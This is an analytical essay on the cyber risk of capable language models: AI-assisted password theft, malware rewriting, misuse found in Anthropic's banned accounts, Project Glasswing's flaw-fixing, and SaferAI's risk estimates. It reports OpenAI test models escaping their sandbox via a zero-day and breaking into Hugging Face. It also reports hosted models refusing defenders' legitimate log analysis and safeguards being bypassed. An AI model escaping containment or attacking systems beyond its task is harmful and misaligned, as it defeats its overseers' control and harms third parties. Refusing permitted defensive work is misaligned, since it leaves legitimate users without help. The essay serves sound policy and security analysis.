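The model's advantage was largest in languages other than English. The researchers translated 1,000 of the texts, half of which contained passwords, into ten languages. The conventional tool found 21 passwords in Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin, less than a tenth of its English total. The model's results varied by only about 6% between languages. People who write in languages that few foreign criminals understand have probably had some protection from this kind of theft, and models weaken it.

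A model can also adapt one attack to different systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet received the same instructions for five web applications written in four programming languages. It changed the login code in all five to record users' passwords, and it restarted four of them. A criminal could write a program to do this to one application, but writing one that works on all five would be much harder.

Some of the experiments showed how unprofitable tailoring attacks still was in 2025. A model searched one million images from the web and found 12 that contained real financial information. At the researchers' estimate of one cent per image, each of the 12 cost more than $800 to find. Prices have since fallen for many tasks, and open-weight models can be especially cheap, but lower prices don't make blackmail possible when a victim has no valuable secrets.

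There is little sign so far that tailoring has changed how attackers get in. When Verizon and Anthropic analysed banned Claude accounts, they found that phishing (tricking people with fraudulent messages) made up 44% of the entry methods the account holders sought help with. Yet phishing's share of the breaches in Verizon's records has barely changed in several years. AI may be helping criminals write better messages without making companies much easier to fool. Verizon's records don't cover fraud against individuals, where the effect could be larger.

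Releasing a model without safeguards probably matters less for tailoring attacks to individual victims than for building exploits, because reading someone's email resembles ordinary office work and is harder for a hosted service to block. In another test, on scanned government files, the researchers got past a hosted model's safeguards for all but 1,067 of 83,741 pages.

### Malware rewritten for each use

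Antivirus software often recognises malware by its signatures, which are distinctive stretches of code. Some malware already rewrites itself to avoid detection, and criminals make variants by hand when a program's source code leaks. Existing tools that rewrite malware usually follow fixed rules, so defenders can learn to recognise the results. A language model could rewrite the code more freely each time.

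*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's finding that at least five families of malware already use language models to write or disguise code as they need it. Google linked some of them to APT28, a hacking group within Russian military intelligence. A provider can't cut off malware by closing an account if the malware relies on a privately run open-weight model.

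Whether rewriting makes attacks more varied depends on what defenders look for. A thousand rewritten copies of a ransomware program are all different files, but they may lock the victim's data in the same way. Security software that matches file signatures would have to recognise each copy, while software that detects the sudden encryption of many files would have the same task as before.

### Newcomers with other motives

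The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes underground markets that sell ready-made AI tools to people with less skill. Most buyers probably hope to earn their money back, so these markets may mainly add attackers who want money. A free model could also attract people who would never pay a criminal for a tool, such as activists, angry former employees or curious teenagers. Several well-known attacks in the early years of the internet had motives other than money. In 1996, for example, hackers defaced the US Department of Justice's website as a protest.

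Most recorded breaches today have a financial motive. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports one for 99% of breaches in healthcare and 98% in finance. The effective number of motives in those industries is therefore barely above one. In education it is about 1.5, with 78% of breaches financial, 21% espionage and 2% ideology. These effective numbers are approximate because a breach can have several motives.

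The figures cover November 2024 to October 2025, so they give a baseline from before the 2026 releases. They count only breaches in which someone obtained confidential data, which excludes cases such as an activist taking a website offline without stealing anything. An increase in politically motivated attacks could therefore appear in other data first.

### Why attackers who share a model may attack alike

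Attacks could also become less varied if attackers let the same few models make their decisions. Language models tend to repeat themselves on open-ended tasks. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) summarises studies in which models' writing was less diverse than people's, and in which different companies' models increasingly resembled one another. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) describes work by Jiang and colleagues that found different models' answers were even more alike than one model's repeated answers. None of this research was about hacking, where an attack can change course depending on how the network responds.

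Balassone and colleagues tested convergence more directly. They had Claude Opus 4.6 play five state hacking groups from Russia, China and North Korea, each with its own goals and preferred techniques, on two simulated networks that AI agents were defending. In all 20 runs, the attacker began by scanning the network, looking for services and guessing passwords. In eight of the ten runs on a simulated company network, it also took over the defenders' device-management software and used it to control machines, a technique that no group's profile included.

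The groups' preferred methods appeared only once an attack had got far enough. On the company network, where every attack succeeded, runs used between 16 and 41 techniques. On a better-segmented military network, where the defences held in nearly every run, most runs used far fewer. Stronger models that get further into a network may therefore use a wider variety of techniques, even if their attacks all start the same way.

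The experiment probably overstates how alike real attackers would be. The researchers used one attacking model with one set of tools, and the company network had an easy way in through software that still used default passwords, so human experts might well have chosen the same route. Real groups can give a model their own tools and instructions, and they can retrain open-weight models.

*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) reports evidence of the opposite from another experiment, in which each model attacked the same practice server 100 times. At the same randomness setting, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite produced 48 distinct attack sequences, the open-weight qwen2.5-coder produced 69, and GPT-4o-mini produced 98. Every model had the same prompt, so most of this variety came from chance and from differences between models.

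The two results conflict less than they seem to. GPT-4o-mini almost never repeated a whole attack sequence, but it attacked the file server first in 82% of its runs. Analysts would therefore see great variety if they compared complete sequences but very little if they looked only at opening moves. Predictable openings would help defenders catch an attack early, even if the rest of each attack is different.

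Hosted models could also make attacks more alike, since many attackers already use the same few services. Releasing open-weight models could increase this similarity if attackers all move to the strongest one. Release could also reduce the similarity if attackers train their own versions, but removing a model's refusals alone is unlikely to change the methods it tends to use.

If convergence occurs, it will also make variety harder to measure. Investigators often identify a hacking group, and infer its aims, from the techniques it uses. In the company-network runs, 55% to 80% of the observed techniques appeared in MITRE's profile of the group the model was imitating. Some of that overlap may come from techniques that many groups share, but the overlap still suggests that a criminal could use a model to pass for a foreign intelligence service, or at least to confuse investigators.

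### Techniques in Anthropic's banned accounts

The largest study of real misuse suggests that attackers have mostly used AI for familiar methods. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) used the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue to classify 13,873 observations of malicious activity from the 832 banned accounts in Anthropic's year-long sample. They found 482 techniques (counting subtypes) across all 14 of the catalogue's tactics, with a median of 16 techniques per account.

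The accounts used Claude for some tasks far more than others. About 560 accounts, or 67%, sought help with developing malware, and 65% with disguising code or files. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used Claude to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network.

Verizon used a slightly smaller set of 793 accounts from the same company to check how unusual the techniques were. For each observation, it counted the malicious programs and hacking tools in MITRE's catalogue that use the same technique. The median count was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Verizon concluded that AI was mainly helping attackers automate and scale up methods that defenders already know how to detect.

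This is good evidence that AI multiplied the use of familiar techniques during that year, but it can't rule out new ones. Every observation had to fit an existing entry in the catalogue, so "rare" means a known technique that few known programs use. Neither study measured how many different flaws or victims the account holders targeted, and an attacker could use a standard technique on software that nobody had attacked before.

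Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points reflect the attacker's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 reflect how much the model and the way of accessing it could help the attacker, and up to 30 reflect actual or possible harm. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain some of the increase.

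The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves, so attackers' risk scores rose without the typical attacker using more techniques. Across all accounts, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27, so the number of techniques alone would account for about 7% of the variation in risk scores.

Attackers shifted their use of AI to later stages of an attack, asking for less help with preparing malware and phishing and more with exploring networks and extracting data. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move between machines had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

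### The November 2025 espionage campaign

The highest-scoring account holder was GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for the group behind a spying operation that the company disclosed in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic attributed the operation with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the attackers used Claude Code to automate 80% to 90% of the work and targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Qasim (2025), in *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign*, says they broke into a small number of those organisations.

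GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues argue that automation set the group apart. The group connected Claude to existing open-source hacking tools, and the model then explored networks, exploited a flaw, collected login details and chose what to try next. People set the direction and controlled the final removal of data.

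The risk score is weak support for this argument because it gives extra points for tools that can automate actions, so a highly automated attacker was likely to score high. The description of the campaign is better evidence. In it, familiar methods became more dangerous because a model could link them with little supervision. MITRE ATT&CK had no entries for this kind of automation, so a list of GTG-1002's techniques would leave out the attacker's most unusual feature.

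The study covers only misuse that Anthropic could see on its own hosted service, and it ended before the release of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. If the attackers who choose open-weight models are also the most interested in unusual techniques, Anthropic's data will make AI-assisted attacks look more conventional than they are.

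## How defenders' use of the same models changes the outcome

Defenders can use cyber-capable models to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. Each fix that users install lowers the chance that an attack succeeds and may discourage some attempts. The hypothetical attack described earlier costs $600 and has a 1% chance of earning $100,000, for an average profit of $400. If half the potential victims install a fix and the attacker can't tell which half, the chance of success drops to 0.5% and the attack loses $100 on average. A criminal working for profit would give up. A spy or an activist might continue, but would succeed half as often.

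Attackers can often check whether a target has fixed a flaw before putting much effort into an attack. Each fix leaves them fewer targets, but the attack stays profitable against everyone who hasn't updated. They can also switch to a different flaw. Fixing flaws therefore reduces attacks most when defenders fix many of them and nearly all users install the updates.

### How one flaw gets fixed

wolfSSL is an open-source cryptography library that billions of devices use. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress update from 22 May, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in the library and built an exploit that could forge certificates, the digital credentials a browser uses to check that it has reached the real site. An attacker could have used one to run a fake bank website that looked genuine.

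Several groups have to act before users are safe from a flaw like this. Under Anthropic's usual process, an outside security firm reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the software's maintainers. Anthropic has a backlog of confirmed flaws that it hasn't reported because it lacks the staff and partners to process them faster. Once maintainers receive a report, they have to design a fix, which takes two weeks on average for a serious flaw. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

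wolfSSL's maintainers had released a fix by the time of the update, but that alone doesn't protect a device with the old version inside it. The manufacturer has to build the new version into its own update, and the owner has to install that. If the manufacturer has stopped supporting the product, the flaw will probably stay there until someone throws the device away.

### How published fixes help attackers

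Security researchers usually wait about 45 days after a patch before they publish the details of a flaw, so that users have time to update. This delay protects users less if a model can work out the flaw from the patch, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox in Epoch AI's experiment. Releasing a patch can then increase the danger to anyone who hasn't installed it.

Suppose 10,000 machines share a flaw that attackers have a 5% chance of discovering independently within a year. If nobody fixes it, the expected number of machines exposed to attack is 500. Now suppose the maintainers publish a fix and 90% of owners install it promptly, but attackers have a 60% chance of turning the patch into an exploit. The expected number rises slightly, to 600, and all of the harm falls on the owners who didn't update.

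The result changes if attackers get better at finding flaws without a patch. If their chance of finding this flaw rises to 30%, leaving it unpatched exposes 3,000 machines. Publishing the fix would expose only 1,000, even if attackers could exploit every patch. The spread of capable models therefore strengthens the case for fixing flaws and makes delaying updates more dangerous.

Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, which gives attackers less time to use a published fix before it reaches users. To estimate the effect roughly, suppose developers publish fixes at a steady rate and ship them in the next release, and attackers need two days to build an exploit. Users would be exposed for an average of about 12 days per fix with a release every four weeks, and about 1.8 days with weekly releases. Both figures exclude the time users take to install the update.

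Ament and colleagues advise developers to shorten the exposure further by keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship and by moving them more quickly from test versions to the main release. Keeping fixes private is awkward for open-source projects, where contributors normally review changes in public.

### What Project Glasswing did with its head start

Anthropic designed Project Glasswing so that defenders could use the capability gap to fix flaws before an open-weight model gave attackers the same ability to find them. Mythos Preview had a 143-day head start over GLM-5.3. The usual period for fixing a reported flaw is 90 days, so for any flaw reported after the first 53 days, that period would not yet have ended when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights.

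By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Cloudflare, which runs much of the infrastructure behind large websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

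Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can measure only the project's open-source work, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco may fix flaws in their own products without announcing it. Anthropic publishes running totals for open-source software. Openwall (2026), a site for security software and mailing lists, preserved some of the May figures, and the latest are on Anthropic's dashboard (2026).

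| Open-source flaws of all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models had found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws with a released fix | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws fixed | 6% | 12% |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. By 20 August, eight days before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, maintainers had had at least 90 days to fix the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May. Even if every fix that Anthropic knew of in November was for one of these flaws, 967 of them (61%) still had no known fix. The head start was therefore too short for maintainers to fix most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported.

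Some of the missing fixes are less worrying than they look, because maintainers may fix a flaw without telling anyone and some reports are wrong. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, but 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went straight to maintainers without that check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. KIberblick reports that the developers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, received five "confirmed" Mythos findings and, after hours of checking, were left with one low-severity flaw.

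The security company VulnCheck is much harsher in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which counts only 217 fixes, just 15 of them since early September. KIberblick traced the difference between this count and the higher figure of 629 to definitions. Anthropic's public ledger lists 217 findings as "fixed", while maintainers have released fixes for 629, whether or not they replied to the report. The larger figure measures progress better, but it is still small. Schneier had complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* about how few flaws were patched and how little detail Anthropic would release.

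VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. It takes this as a sign that the flaws aren't very useful to attackers. But we would also expect few exploited flaws if the project were working and defenders had fixed the dangerous ones in time, so the figure doesn't show which explanation is right.

The number of findings marked as duplicates in the ledger rose from two to 1,670 between September and November. Such a sudden jump is probably partly due to a change in record-keeping. But if many of the duplicates are flaws that other people found independently, attackers could be finding them too while the reports are pending.

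Organisations that pay people to fix flaws have done better. In three weeks, companies using Claude Opus 4.7 on their own code patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, largely because they didn't have to go through volunteers, according to Anthropic. *Java library vulnerabilities* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that IBM and Red Hat fixed over 400 previously unknown flaws in Java libraries. The companies haven't disclosed which libraries or how serious the flaws were. More money for maintainers might therefore protect open-source software more than another flaw-finding model would.

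### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-known defensive use of an open-weight model came in July 2026, after an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) confirmed on 21 July that its own models had carried out the attack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. To test how well the models could build exploits, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and run them without its usual classifiers. The models used a zero-day to escape the test environment and reach the internet, then attacked Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold material useful for the test.

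Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the models uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's servers. They collected login credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort alerts, flagged the intrusion. The security team then had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what the attackers had touched.

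The team first tried hosted models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. GLM-5.2, running on Hugging Face's own servers, did the analysis in hours rather than the usual days. The attackers' data and the stolen credentials stayed on the company's systems.

This is strong evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that won't refuse and that they can run privately. It also shows that keeping a model's weights closed doesn't prevent attacks, since the developer can still lose control of the model. OpenAI later brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme, but a victim can't count on passing vetting during a break-in. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own infrastructure before an attack.

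The incident is weaker evidence for releasing every later, stronger model. Hugging Face needed a model to read logs, which is a different skill from building exploits, and GLM-5.2 was good enough at it. GLM-5.3 is much better at building exploits, but nothing in Hugging Face's account suggests that the investigation needed that skill. The company wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

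### The case for giving defenders the weights

Z.ai's main argument for publishing GLM-5.3, as Baptista and Chen report, was that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams rather than controlled by a few closed providers. A volunteer who maintains a small library may never get into a vetted access programme, even if thousands of companies depend on the code.

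A volunteer maintainer can download an open-weight model without applying for access. A hospital can use one to check a system that holds patient records without sending the records to an outside company, and a security tester can build an exploit to prove a flaw is real without setting off a filter. Nobody can take away a downloaded model later, whereas users of Fable 5 lost access in June. If a maintainer uses an open-weight model to fix a flaw in a shared library, everyone who installs the new version benefits, including people who have never used AI.

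Z.ai has done some of this work itself. According to eWeek, its disclosure ledger listed 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects when the company announced GLM-5.3. These are Z.ai's own figures. Axios reports that Z.ai also offered to have a GLM model scan maintainers' code. As with Glasswing, the number of flaws found is a poor measure of safety until someone fixes them.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says restrictions mainly hold back people who follow the rules. "Attackers are already using agents, and they obviously don't respect any guardrails," he told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. His company's business depends on open models and Z.ai sells AI services, so both benefit if people accept this argument, but that doesn't make it wrong. If attackers already have a capable model, denying defenders an equally capable one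 leaves them worse off.

Closed developers have tried to meet some of these needs without releasing weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic began letting business customers scan code with Mythos 5. Customers receive the results but can't use the model directly. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that Anthropic also committed $35 million in credits to open-source security, and in October reorganised its programmes for security users into three levels of access.

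Scanning as a service weakens much of the argument about small teams, because a maintainer who receives a good report doesn't need the model that produced it. It doesn't help organisations that can't send their code outside or don't want to depend on a foreign company that could withdraw the service. These organisations still have no good substitute for a model they can run themselves.

### Why defenders may benefit more slowly

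Delangue has also argued that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, the safety nonprofit that tested GLM-5.2, calls this overstated. According to The Next Web, he argues that attackers move faster than defenders, because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. He thinks developers shouldn't release dangerous capabilities as open source.

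The steps involved in fixing wolfSSL's flaw support his point about speed. An attacker can use a new model on the day it is released and needs only a working exploit and a victim. A defender who finds the same flaw that day has to wait for a maintainer to fix it, manufacturers to pass on the fix and users to install it. A better model can shorten the search for flaws and help write the patch, but a hospital may still delay an update that requires taking a scanner out of use.

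Attackers also need only one way in. If a company has 100 machines and each has a 98% chance of being up to date, independently of the others, there is an 87% chance that at least one isn't. Many organisations do much worse than 98%. Flaws can last a long time, as they do in the outdated modems in Verizon's study and in power plants that go years without updates. Better models can find more flaws in such equipment, but more patches won't help owners who don't install today's.

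This reply applies less to defences that don't depend on patching. If a company separates its systems, requires a second proof of identity at login and watches for unusual behaviour, an attacker who breaks into one outdated machine may not reach the whole network. Anthropic recommends such measures because they work even when a patch is late. Hugging Face detected its intruders through monitoring, after they had used flaws it didn't know about. A small firm with no security staff is less likely to put these measures in place, whatever model it can download.

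Releasing cyber-capable models without misuse safeguards helps skilled defenders who lack access to the best hosted models, but it probably does most damage to organisations that can't respond quickly. These organisations benefit from the defenders' work only if the fixes reach them, so the overall effect could be good for well-maintained software and bad for neglected devices.

### Which parts of the dispute researchers can measure

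Researchers can already partly measure the time from discovery to fix. Anthropic publishes a hash for each finding it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a short code computed from the finding's details that doesn't reveal them but lets anyone check later that they haven't changed. Once the details are public, researchers can compare the dates of the finding and the fix, though they have to rely on Anthropic's records for when it made the finding. Software companies could make the time from fix to installation measurable too by publishing how quickly their users install updates.

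Refusals are also easy to test. Researchers could give hosted and open-weight models the same logs from real incidents and count how often safeguards block the analysis. Repeating the test with vetted accounts would show whether better access rules can solve Hugging Face's problem or whether defenders need the weights.

To measure how much a head start helps defenders, researchers could give GLM-5.3 old versions of programs that still contain flaws Mythos Preview found, and count how many of those flaws it finds. A low count would suggest that attackers with GLM-5.3 couldn't easily have found the flaws themselves, while a high count would mean that every reported but unfixed flaw was urgent. The researchers would have to use flaws whose details weren't in GLM-5.3's training data.

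The overall balance is much harder to measure, and Ament and colleagues explicitly make no claim about it. Companies don't report all the flaws they fix, and people who run open-weight models for defence leave no more of a central record than attackers do. Nobody can count the attacks that criminals decided not to attempt. Researchers could compare attacks on programs that defenders scanned early with attacks on similar programs scanned later. They would have to adjust for Glasswing's initial focus on critical software, which attackers were already more likely to target.

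## How researchers estimate the added risk

Before releasing a model, most large AI companies test its capabilities against a threshold they set in advance. If the model reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards or delays the release. A few research groups also estimate the harm attackers would do with the model, in attacks or dollars per year. These estimates are rough, and none measures exactly the harm added by publishing a model without safeguards, but they show which assumptions such a measurement would depend on.

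### Companies' capability thresholds

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the thresholds that companies had published by January. OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability as "High" if it removes bottlenecks to attacking at scale, for example by automating entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A model meets Amazon's threshold if it provides material help that would let a moderately skilled person find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. Meta defines its threshold by outcomes, such as an automated break-in at a large company that has fully updated its software.

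Many of the definitions rest on words like "meaningful" or "material", which a company that wants to release a model can interpret in its own favor. Magic, a smaller developer, is unusual in giving a number. One of its tests is whether a model cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding zero-days at least tenfold. OpenAI once proposed a doubling of productivity on key attack tasks as a threshold, but later dropped it.

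Even a precise threshold doesn't show how much harm will follow. If two models both cut the cost of finding zero-days tenfold, both cross Magic's threshold. But if one developer gives access to 100 vetted organisations and the other publishes the weights, many more attackers can use the second model. The harm also depends on how many people want to attack, what they choose to attack and how quickly system owners install patches. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such thresholds with aviation, where US regulators limit the failure itself by requiring that faults that would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flying hours.

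Many companies also judge a new model against the models people can already use. Jackson and colleagues warn that this can gradually make intolerable risks look normal. If each release raises the risk 20% above its previous level, five releases multiply it by about 2.5, even though no single increase looks large.

Companies and lawmakers don't agree on how much harm is too much. Halstead and Righetti (2026) point out in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* that California's law on frontier AI uses a threshold of $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI tracks abilities that could cause more than $100 billion in damage. They also note that Anthropic's 2026 safety policy leaves out cyber risk, although other companies' policies include it. Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) and DeepSeek both develop strong open-weight models. When Jackson and colleagues did their analysis, Z.ai had promised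 a safety framework but not published one, and DeepSeek had not promised one.

### Multiplying attackers, attempts, success and damage

A risk model starts with the harm and works out what would have to change for it to grow. The simplest version multiplies the factors that determine the number of successful attacks by the damage each one does:

Expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

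Suppose 200 attacks succeed each year, as in the first example of counting attacks, and each costs the victim $50,000. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises each of the four factors by 20%, the damage rises to about $20.7 million, because 1.2 to the fourth power is about 2.07. A test of any one factor would show only the 20% increase.

Because the four estimates are multiplied together, their errors multiply too. If each estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the result could be off by a factor of 16. Researchers therefore usually report a range. Comparing two situations is often more reliable than estimating the total for either one, because some of the errors affect both.

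### SaferAI's nine scenarios

The December 2025 study by Murray and colleagues at SaferAI is the most detailed public attempt to apply this formula to AI-assisted attacks. They first divided cyberattacks by attacker, target and method, and chose nine combinations with four security experts. The OC levels come from RAND and range from amateurs to leading states.

| Attacker | Attack | Estimated annual damage with late-2025 AI, compared with no AI |
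|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing and fraudulent business emails | Higher (the largest rise) |
| OC2 | Data theft and extortion using bought passwords | Higher |
| OC2 | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | Higher |
| OC3 | Flooding a company's services with traffic | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a small company | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a large company | Lower |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure site | Higher |
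| OC4 | Sabotage of a large infrastructure site | Higher |
| OC5 | Espionage | Lower |

Estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in the other two. The researchers kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the results don't show that AI raises the risk from a similar share of all cyberattacks. For the same reason, the two falls are more surprising than the seven rises.

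For each scenario, the team estimated the four factors assuming attackers get no useful help from AI. They drew on police and government reports, security companies' data and past cases, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. A security expert reviewed each set of numbers. In their model, an attack succeeds only if every step does. This keeps the model manageable but leaves out partial successes, such as when an intruder copies half the files before being noticed.

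### From benchmark scores to damage

To link a model's test scores to the four factors, the researchers reviewed more than 20 benchmarks and chose two. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag problems, which the researchers ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to find flaws, and a model has to detect, exploit or patch them. The researchers matched each factor to one of the benchmarks and picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark.

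Experts then estimated what attackers could do with a model that had solved a given task and all the easier ones. For example, they might estimate how likely an attacker with such a model is to gain wider permissions inside a small company's network. They had to rely on judgement because no data connects solving a particular task with breaking into a particular kind of company.

Murray and colleagues invited 43 security experts, and nine agreed. The experts worked on a single scenario, ransomware against a small company, which had ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to make 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts answered alone, discussed their reasons in an online workshop, and then answered again. This is a form of the Delphi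 method, which aims to let experts learn from one another without deferring to the most forceful speaker.

Repeating this for all nine scenarios would have taken too much of the experts' time. For the other eight, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five imaginary security experts and asked it to answer as each of them. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

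The last step was Monte Carlo sampling, which shows how uncertainty in the individual estimates affects the total. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values to get one possible figure for annual damage. It repeats this many times. If a tenth of the results are above $1 billion, the estimated chance that expected annual damage is above $1 billion is 10%. Using one expert at a time preserves any tendency that expert has to be optimistic or pessimistic about every factor. Mixing different experts' answers would partly cancel out these tendencies.

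The result describes uncertainty about an average year, not the chance of an exceptionally bad one. Murray and colleagues suggest modelling rare disasters separately because experts find them hard to include in an estimate of the average.

### Which factors drove the increase

Volume uplift, the growth in attempted attacks, was largest for OC1 phishing and OC2 data breaches, both with late-2025 AI and with a hypothetical model that could solve every task on the two benchmarks. The simulated experts attributed the phishing result to the fact that AI could already write personalised emails and collect information about victims. This is plausible, but neither benchmark tests a model's ability to deceive people, so phishing, the scenario with the largest rise, had one of the weakest links between test scores and real attacks.

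To compare the four factors, the researchers calculated each one's share of the total change in risk. Because total risk is the product of the factors, they used logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Suppose AI doubles the number of attackers, raises attempts per attacker by 10%, raises the chance of success by half, and raises damage per success by 20%. Total risk then grows almost fourfold. The increase in attackers accounts for about 50% of the growth, the chance of success for 29%, damage for 13%, and attempts for 7%.

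In the actual study, no factor dominated across the nine scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest. This suggests that if AI makes attacks more frequent, it may do so more by bringing in new attackers than by speeding up existing ones. But in their forum study, Hughes and colleagues found that many newcomers struggled to produce anything useful, so the number of attackers may grow less than the simulated experts assumed.

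The steps that contributed most to higher success rates were getting into the target's systems, running the attacker's software, gaining wider permissions, moving between machines, and doing the final damage. Their ranking varied widely between scenarios. Getting in was among the largest contributors for some attacks, but its estimated chance of success fell for others.

The results on larger targets were mixed. In the model, the numbers of ransomware attackers and successful attacks rose clearly for small companies but only slightly for large ones, which is little evidence that AI would let criminal groups move up to richer victims. For infrastructure, the number of attackers choosing large sites grew relative to the number choosing small ones, but successful attacks increased less at the large sites. AI might therefore lead to more attempts on large targets before it helps many of those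 attempts succeed.

### Why estimated risk sometimes fell

The simulated experts said that AI tools from 2025 might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. That could be true of an intelligence service with well-tested methods of its own, although a service that found the tools unhelpful could stop using them. The simulated experts acknowledged this possibility for espionage, but their small reductions to several factors still multiplied into a noticeable fall in the estimated risk.

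The other cause was statistical. Some baseline estimates had a long upper tail, meaning a small chance of a very high value, which pulls up the average. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges for attacks with AI, so the average could fall even when their best guess did not.

For quantities such as the number of attackers, the study calculates the average by adding the lowest value, four times the best guess, and the highest value, then dividing by six. If the baseline best guess is 10 attackers, with a range of 5 to 60, the average is 17.5. If a simulated expert then gives a best guess of 11 with AI, with a range of 8 to 14, the average is 11. The best guess has risen by 10%, but the average has fallen by 37%. This fall reflects how the expert expressed uncertainty and isn't evidence that AI makes attackers less dangerous.

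### Human and simulated experts

Human and simulated experts both estimated one of the scenarios, which let the researchers compare them. The simulated experts' probabilities differed from the humans' by less than 6% on average and never by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower, by as much as 70%. These differences compounded, so the increase in total risk based on the human experts' estimates was in some cases more than ten times the increase based on the simulated experts' estimates.

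The study's figures for attack frequency (volume uplift) combine two quantities, and humans and simulated experts agreed least when estimating quantities. The humans gave higher estimates. If they would also have done so in the eight scenarios that no human panel estimated, the true increase could be much larger than the study suggests. But the humans' estimates may also be too high, since nobody knows the correct values.

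The human experts weren't always consistent. One gave a value for attacks with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less risk from a more capable model, even though their instructions said it could do everything the weaker one could.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures until further research validates them. They consider the results more useful for comparing risks and finding where experts disagree. That seems right for the human estimates but less so for comparisons between scenarios, because the statistical effect that caused some of the decreases could also have made the increases elsewhere smaller.

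### What unrestricted access leaves out

The study assumes that attackers can use all of a model's dangerous abilities, by getting past a hosted model's safeguards or by modifying an open-weight model. It compares this with a world without useful AI, so it doesn't isolate the effect of missing safeguards.

Murray and colleagues suggest adding a fifth factor, the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access, but they left it out because people could still jailbreak even the leading models, so determined attackers could probably use most of those models' abilities. The case for including it is stronger now, since the attackers in Anthropic's recent cases used its weaker models, not Fable or Mythos. The factor would need a different value for each type of attacker, since a filter may stop most amateurs but few intelligence services.

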